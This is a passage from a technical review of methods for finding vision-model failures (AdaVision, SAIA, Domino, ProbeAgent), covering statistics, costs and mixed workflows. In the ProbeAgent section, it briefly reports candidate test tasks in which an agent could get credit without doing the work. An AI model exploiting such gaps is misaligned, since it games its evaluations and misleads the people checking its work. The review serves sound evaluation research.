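This calculation fits the ten separate agents that the SAIA researchers used for comparison. It is only a rough guide to a single agent's ten rounds, which are not independent because the agent uses each round's results to write the next hypothesis. The chance of at least one misleading result in those ten rounds still can't exceed 10 × 0.59% = 5.9%, as long as each round on its own has a 0.59% chance of producing one.

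But the chance in each round may be much higher, because pictures in the same round aren't independent either. They come from one prompt writer and one generator, and may share a feature that nobody asked for. In an extreme case, the 20 pictures might fall into four batches of five, with all the pictures in a batch scoring alike. To be right about at least 16 pictures, a worthless hypothesis would then need to be right about all four batches, which has a 1 in 16 chance, or 6%. Over ten independent tries, the chance of this happening at least once would be 48%.

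When a person or a program searches through many topics, a topic can look worse than it is by chance. Suppose that a model fails 10% of the time in each of 20 topics, and the tester looks at 20 pictures from each. The chance that at least one topic shows five or more failures, a rate of 25% or higher, is about 59%. On fresh pictures, that topic's failure rate would most likely be closer to 10%.

The tester can allow for this by requiring more correct predictions. A threshold of 17 out of 20 reduces the chance to 0.13% per hypothesis, or 1.3% for ten, if the pictures are independent. It is safer to treat the earlier tests as a search, pick one hypothesis, and test it once on a new set of pictures from a different source. SAIA checks each conclusion on new pictures, but it can run that check up to ten times, so a conclusion that passes in a late round still needs a final test.

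### Looking for the same error in a new setting

A high failure rate on fresh pictures shows that the failure is common within the topic, but not that the tester has explained it correctly. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for software agents that edit code, use websites or work in a terminal. Its method does not involve vision models, but two of its steps also apply to them.

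When an agent fails a task, a language model proposes an explanation that includes what triggered the error. For example, the agent may have computed a total and stopped without saving the report it had to deliver. The program then builds new tasks that keep this trigger and change the rest, such as the subject, data or file format. A spreadsheet task might become a database task that still ends with a file to deliver. The same agent attempts the new tasks, and a language model judges whether it repeats the error.

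Huang and colleagues attribute an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks. Several occurrences in one task count only once. The program proposed 239 explanations and tested 119 of them.

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| The error recurred in no new task | 48 |
| It recurred in fewer than two thirds of them | 26 |
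| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| The program tested fewer than three new tasks | 25 |

About half of the 94 fully tested explanations had no support outside the original task, even though each had seemed to fit the failure. Some may still be right, because an error that affects 30% of such tasks would be absent from all three test tasks 34% of the time.

The new tasks all contain the suspected trigger, so they can't show whether the error also occurs without it. An agent that forgets to save its work in 30% of all runs, whatever the task, could easily appear to confirm the hypothesis. With three runs per task, it would make the error at least once in about 66% of tasks, and in at least two out of three tasks 73% of the time. Useful comparison tasks would still require a saved file but change the suspected condition, since the error can't occur when there is nothing to save. In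 the banana example, the right-hand column of the four cells provides this comparison.

A check on the wording of failure descriptions also carries over. Huang and colleagues group similar failures and have a language model describe each group. They accept a description only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the 15 most similar failures outside it. Their program could not produce such a description for 29 of the 565 groups.

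This guards against descriptions that are true but too broad. Gao and colleagues' testers found failures with bananas on countertops and with bananas in woven baskets. "Bananas among household objects" fits both but would hide that they may have different causes. People also have trouble spotting vague descriptions. When two annotators compared failures with a similar description from the wrong group, they failed to reject it in 10 of 60 cases.

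These contrasting cases are all failures. A tester should also include similar-looking pictures that the model gets right, because a description of the failures that also fits those pictures does not isolate the cause.

To apply both steps to the countertop hypothesis, the tester would keep the countertop and change everything else, using a different kitchen, a different camera angle, daylight instead of lamplight, and a bunch of bananas instead of one. If the "microwave" errors persist through these changes and stay rare when the countertop is gone, the hypothesis has withstood a serious attempt to refute it.

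Huang and colleagues also found that the tests needed checking. Each new task had to accept a reference solution and reject an agent that did nothing. A separate reviewer then rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed this check, most often because an agent could get credit without doing the work. The researchers still found a wrong expected answer or an unclear format in 6 of the 20 finished tasks they examined by hand. A vision test can be checked in a similar way by having a person answer from the picture alone. If the person can't tell that there is a banana, the model's failure to do so is only weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

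### A checklist for reporting a failure

1. Fresh sample: give the failure rate on pictures drawn from the written description, without any that the search had already found, and include the number of pictures and the 95% interval.
2. Comparison group: give the rate on pictures from the same source that lack the suspected cause.
3. Second image source: repeat both measurements on pictures from somewhere else.
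4. Stopping rule: state how many pictures you planned to mark, and whether you kept to the plan.
5. Number of hypotheses tried: count every hypothesis or topic that you tested, including the ones you dropped.

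## Choosing between a person, a program and an agent

The three kinds of loop differ in depth, meaning how much they reveal, and in the resources they use. To compare them, a tester needs definitions of both that apply to all three.

### Defining depth and cost

Depth has four parts.

1. Rounds of refinement: how many times the results changed the hypothesis. Going from "banana" to "banana on kitchen countertop" is one round.
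2. Specificity: how closely the final description fits the failures. If it is specific, the model often fails on fresh pictures that match it and rarely fails on similar pictures that don't.
3. Separation of causes: whether the loop can tell the effect of the countertop from the effect of the cupboards that usually appear with it.
4. Reach: whether the loop can find causes that only work in combination, or that nobody would have put on a list.

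The number of rounds is the easiest thing to count, but it measures effort rather than depth. A loop that ends with "bananas indoors" after ten rounds has less depth than one that narrows the failure to bananas on a countertop in two.

Cost also has four parts: human hours, machine hours, fees for commercial models, and labels, where a label is one person's mark on one picture. For any of these,

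cost per confirmed failure = (cost of searching + cost of checking every candidate) / number of confirmed failures

The time per confirmed failure includes the time spent on candidates that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a two-hour search yields ten candidates, and each takes ten minutes to check. The total is 220 minutes, which is 27.5 minutes per confirmed failure if eight candidates are confirmed and 110 minutes if only two are.

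### AdaVision against Domino

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino, the better of the two slice discovery algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' study. Each method proposed five topics for each of six ImageNet categories (banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle).

Domino works in a single pass. It groups ImageNet's validation pictures of a category by their CLIP embeddings and by whether the target model got them wrong, forming 25 candidate groups and keeping the best five. One version captions each group by filling the blanks in templates such as "a photo of banana and ___" and choosing the result that best matches the group. The other uses OFA-Huge to caption every picture and keeps the caption closest to the group's average.

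For AdaVision, one person tested ViT-H/14 on each category for 20 minutes, and the researchers selected the five topics with the most failures. They then measured the failure rate of each topic on 50 new images from LAION-5B.

| Method | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 | Unusable topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% | None |
| Domino, template captions | 8.6% | 20.44% | 61.6% |
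| Domino, OFA captions | 7.33% | 25.45% | 33.3% |

AdaVision's topics had 3.3 to 3.9 times Domino's failure rate on ViT-H/14, and 2.2 to 2.8 times on ResNet-50. The failure rates exclude unusable topics, whose captions made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", or left out the object, such as a caption about oranges and an apple for a group of lemons. Judging by the lists in the paper's appendix, Domino's 8.6% failure rate is an average over only about 10 topics and its 7.33% over about 15, compared with 30 for AdaVision.

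The comparison favoured AdaVision in some ways, most importantly in the supply of pictures. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per category, so a classifier that gets 90% of the bananas right leaves Domino about five errors to form five groups from. With Domino's usual settings, the groups for these models contained no errors, and the researchers had to increase the weight it gives to errors. AdaVision users could search billions of pictures, and the fresh test pictures came from the same collection. AdaVision's topics also held up on pictures from Google, but the researchers did not run that check on Domino's.

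The people involved may also have helped. One of the researchers ran the sessions on candles and wine bottles, which supplied 10 of the 30 topics. The researcher had not tested ViT-H/14 on those objects before and kept to the same 20-minute limit, but presumably knew the tool better than a participant with ten minutes' practice. The paper doesn't state who marked the fresh pictures, or whether they knew which method had proposed each topic.

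Choosing the five topics with the most failures is less of a problem, because a topic that had looked bad only by luck would have fewer failures on the fresh pictures. The comparison also used Domino's best five groups. On ResNet-50, Domino had an advantage because its groups came from that model's own errors, while AdaVision's topics came from sessions on ViT-H/14.

The result is good evidence that a person using an iterative loop and a huge image collection finds more severe failures than one pass over a small set of errors. We can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the person, the loop or the collection. A fairer test would give both methods the same images and the same number of human labels.

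It also provides little evidence about scripted loops that test their own captions, such as Wiles and colleagues' program. Gao and colleagues claim failure rates "orders of magnitude higher" than that program's. On ResNet-50, which both studies tested, AdaVision's failure rate was 56.93%, and the rates for the program's three published descriptions were 0.64% to 6.31%, a difference of 9 to 89 times. But the studies used different objects, and the program measured its rates on generated pictures, which may be unusually easy to classify.

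### What the loops cost to run

SAIA has the clearest published figures for cost, time and hardware. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, ten rounds cost about $3 in model fees, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers ran everything else on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. An average experiment used about 20 GB, so the card can probably run only one investigation at a time.

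For MAIA, MIT CSAIL warns of "prohibitive rate limits and costs" with commercial image tools and notes that GPT-4V has similar limits, but gives no figure with the warning. The cost can be roughly estimated from SAIA, since each SAIA round is a MAIA-style investigation followed by a check. A MAIA-style run with SAIA's backbone and tools would cost at most about 30 cents and take up to 20 minutes.

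Scripted loops vary far more in running time. Le Coz and colleagues' search needs about 12 minutes of machine time per combination of attributes. Testing 40% of its 1,032 combinations would take about 83 hours for one dog classifier, longer than SAIA would take even if it ran all ten rounds, but the search measures accuracy on 50 pictures for each combination it tests. Wiles and colleagues' 9.1 million pictures of Persian cats would take about 2,500 hours at one second per picture.

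Guimard and colleagues' program needs much less computation because it retrieves pictures instead of generating them. Their published examples for minibuses and birdhouses have 21 and 24 attribute values, which means 420 and 480 pictures at 20 per value. A graphics card can classify that many in seconds, although downloading them takes longer. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is free to download and small enough to run on the same card, so the program can be run without fees.

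SAIA's $3 is the price with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the backbone. The most comparable prices for 2026 backbones come from research on language models. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) ran the HYVE agent on 84 tasks, each about a circuit (a group of connected components inside a model). The average fee per task was $1.76 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, $0.92 with GPT-5.4 and $0.40 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude scored highest on three measures, but Gemini had the best task accuracy at less than a quarter of the price. A self-hosted Qwen-3-Coder had no fees but took about 10 hours of GPU time, or 7 minutes per task.

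These tasks don't involve images, so the costs don't apply directly to vision. They still suggest that the choice of backbone can affect cost more than the number of rounds does, since going from two rounds to four only doubles the cost.

Iteration costs much more than a single pass, though the total can still be small. In *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, four rounds of testing and revision cost 34 times as much as a single-pass explanation, but only $0.006 per feature with the small model GPT-4o mini. The paper projects a cost below $0.13 with frontier models.

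### A budget for 100 concepts

Suppose a team wants to examine 100 of a classifier's labels. A trained person who spends 20 minutes on each needs about 33 hours, not counting breaks.

Most SAIA runs end after two to four rounds. If fees rise in proportion to rounds, each round costs 30 cents and each concept costs $0.60 to $1.20, so 100 concepts cost $60 to $120. The machine time is

- at least 100 × 2 rounds × 10 minutes = 33 hours
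- at most 100 × 4 rounds × 20 minutes = 133 hours

on one card. Four cards would bring the upper figure back to 33 hours. If every run went to the ten-round limit, the fees would reach $300 and the machine time 167 to 333 hours. The assumption about fees may be slightly pessimistic, because an agent's record of earlier experiments grows as it works, and a longer record costs more to process. Early rounds may then cost less than 30 cents.

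At a wage of $50 an hour, the person's search would cost about $1,700. The agent's search looks far cheaper, but it produces something different. After 20 minutes with AdaVision, the tester has several topics, each with real pictures that the model got wrong. SAIA produces one sentence about an attribute that raises or lowers the model's score, along with the scores of 20 generated pictures, all of which the model may still label correctly.

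Confirming either result as a failure takes more human time. A person who spends 5 seconds on each picture needs about 8 minutes to mark 50 new pictures of the suspected failure and 50 comparison pictures. Checking 100 SAIA conclusions this way adds about 14 hours of human work to a search that needed almost none.

The human time per confirmed failure then depends on what share of the conclusions are confirmed. If half of SAIA's are, each confirmed failure takes about 17 minutes. If one in ten is, it takes 83 minutes. The 40 people in the AdaVision user study spent a total of 12 hours and found at least 40 topics that reached the threshold, or at most 18 minutes per topic. Adding 8 minutes to check each topic brings this to 26 minutes if every topic is confirmed. To use less human time than that, SAIA would need about a third of its conclusions to be confirmed. Its published evaluation doesn't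 show whether that many would be, because it measures whether SAIA finds reliances, not whether those reliances cause wrong answers.

### The three kinds side by side

In the table, M marks a measured or reported result, and I marks an inference from the loop's design or from the calculations above.

| | Person (AdaVision) | Fixed program | Agent (SAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of refinement | As many as time allows (I) | From none to hundreds, depending on the program (M) | Usually 2 to 4 (M) |
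| Specificity | 28% average failure rate on fresh pictures (M) | 0.6% to 6.3% for Wiles and colleagues' three descriptions (M) | Predicts scores better than a MAIA-style agent does (M) |
| Separation of causes | Depends on the person thinking of the right comparison (I) | Good for causes on its list (I) | Designs its own comparisons, but can settle on a stand-in for the cause (M) |
| Combined causes | Possible, if the person suspects them (I) | Good if the program tests combinations (I) | Found both in 4 of 5 AND models and 1 of 5 OR models (M) |
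| Unexpected causes | Good (M) | Poor outside its list (I) | Good, but weaker for reversed associations (M) |
| Human search time per class | 20 minutes (M) | Little, after setup (I) | Little, after setup (I) |
| Machine time per class | Little (I) | Minutes to about 2,500 hours (I) | 20 to 80 minutes (I) |
| Model fees per class | Small, for topic suggestions (I) | None with free models (I) | $0.60 to $1.20 (I) |
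| Labels to confirm one candidate | 100 (I) | 100 (I) | 100 (I) |
| Human time per confirmed failure | 26 minutes if every topic survives (I) | 8 minutes divided by the share that survives (I) | 8 minutes divided by the share that survives (I) |

The specificity row can't be used to rank the three kinds, because each column measures something different. A study could compare them directly by having a person, a program and an agent test the same model on the same classes, then measuring all their descriptions on the same kind of fresh pictures.

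The evidence that the agent finds unexpected causes is also weaker than it looks. The SAIA researchers measured how varied its hypotheses were by comparing their CLIP text embeddings. The reported average similarity was 0.073 between hypotheses about the same model and 0.094 between the correct descriptions of all 130 benchmark models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* concludes that the agent explores a wide range of explanations. But CLIP usually gives two short English sentences a similarity well above 0.5, so these numbers may be distances. If so, the lower number would mean that the hypotheses were less varied than the correct descriptions, which would support the opposite conclusion.

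### The case for each kind

Gao and colleagues argue for keeping a person in the loop because automatic grouping works worst on the best models. A model that is nearly perfect on its test set leaves few errors to group, and those few may have nothing in common. A person can revise a description that new pictures don't support, and ignore failures that don't matter for the product. AdaVision's results support this argument, but it has less force against a program that collects new pictures than against one that starts from a fixed set of errors.

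The argument for a fixed program is that it can help people who could not easily test a model themselves. Guimard and colleagues consider a user who downloads a classifier from a public library. The model's documentation may be missing or may not cover the intended use, and the user may have no labelled pictures or lack the expertise to collect them. A program that needs only a description of the task can still give this user a list of suspected weaknesses. A program can also adapt if its designer feeds the results back into it. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* reports that its trained questioner found 126 failures, against 109 for the best baseline. The questions became more complex during training, and some kinds of failure appeared only after the questioner had exploited the target's basic weaknesses.

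MIT CSAIL argues for agents because both alternatives have limits. Studying a model by hand is slow and expensive, since researchers have to explore data, form hypotheses and run controlled experiments. Automatic methods that label a model's components in one pass are cheap, but they are useful for little beyond generating hypotheses. An agent is meant to combine the flexibility of a human experimenter with the scale of a program. The closest evidence for this is that MAIA, MIT CSAIL's agent, described synthetic neurons about as well as human experts did, though that is an easier task than finding failures. MIT CSAIL also states that MAIA "augments, but does not replace, human oversight".

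### Matching the loop to the job

A person should lead a safety review of one class, such as pedestrians in a driving system, because the search takes hours at most and missing a serious failure would be far worse than spending that time. One session isn't enough, since 12 of the 40 AdaVision participants found no topic that reached the threshold. If each session independently had a 70% chance of finding at least one, three sessions would have a 97% chance. But the review has to find every serious failure, so it makes sense to keep adding people until new sessions stop producing new topics. An agent is also worth adding at this scale because it costs about a dollar and may try comparisons that the people didn't consider.

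For a sweep of 1,000 classes, a person would need 333 hours at 20 minutes per class. SAIA would cost $600 to $1,200 and take two to eight weeks on one graphics card. Guimard and colleagues' program would have to classify fewer than half a million pictures, so it is the natural place to start.

However, its output needs careful reading. When it used pictures from Bing to test a face classifier, 14.2% of the biases it reported matched a labelled bias in the right direction, 7.3% matched one but had the direction wrong, and 78.5% matched no label, so these could be discoveries or mistakes. The researchers also had a vision-language model label the attributes in ImageNet's validation pictures, then compared the biases found with those labels to the ones the program reported. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), agreement for four classifiers was 0.26 to 0.32 with Bing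 and 0.20 to 0.21 with Conceptual Captions 12M. That is enough to suggest which classes to examine first, but too weak to justify reporting a bias.

In a specialised field such as medical imaging, neither the agent nor AdaVision works well without changes. CLIP may not distinguish the pictures that matter, and an image generator may draw a convincing X-ray that is medically wrong. Testing therefore requires real pictures from the field and an expert who can judge the model's answers. If a hospital's records list the scanner, the ward and the patient's age for every X-ray, a simple program can compute the failure rate for each value and each pair of values, without CLIP or a generator. The expert can then look through the worst groups for a cause that the records don't list, such as a tube or a marker in the picture. An agent could help later if its designer replaced the image generator with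 a search of the hospital's archive.

### Mixed arrangements

The simplest combination is an agent that searches and a person who confirms. The agent can run overnight, and SAIA can export each run as an interactive report with every prompt, picture and score. The person first looks through the report for pictures that don't match their prompts, then tests the conclusion on new photographs. The person's time therefore goes to catching confirmation bias and faulty pictures, where MIT CSAIL considers human attention most necessary. But the person can only correct what the agent reports, so if the agent never tests the effect of snow, the report will contain nothing about snow to check.

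The order can also be reversed. A person uses AdaVision to find a group of failures, such as bananas on countertops, then gives the pictures to an agent to test whether the countertop, the cupboards or the lighting causes the failures. The agent can edit dozens of pictures to vary one feature at a time, which is tedious for a person. The agent also starts from real failures this way, whereas SAIA normally starts from the highest-scoring pictures.

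For large jobs, a program can narrow the field before an agent starts. *AnyBottle* does this to build classifiers that base their decisions on a short list of visual concepts. From a pool of thousands of unnamed concepts inside an image model, a program adds one at a time to the list, choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining disagreement between the new classifier and a more complex one. When the list is complete, usually with a few dozen concepts, a MAIA-style agent runs experiments to name them. *AnyBottle* argues that running these experiments on the whole pool would cost too much, and that a person should still check the names. The person should also check how the classifier uses each concept, since a correctly named concept such as "snow" may still be a bad reason to label a dog a husky.

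A team could apply the same order to the sweep of 1,000 classes. The program ranks them all, SAIA investigates the worst 100 for $60 to $120, and a person tests the 30 most worrying conclusions in about 4 hours. The main risk is that the program ranks a bad class too low and nobody looks at it again. To measure this, the team can put a random 20 of the other 900 classes through the same steps, which adds $12 to $24 in fees. If those classes have confirmed failures as often as the 100 the program selected, its ranking is no better than chance.
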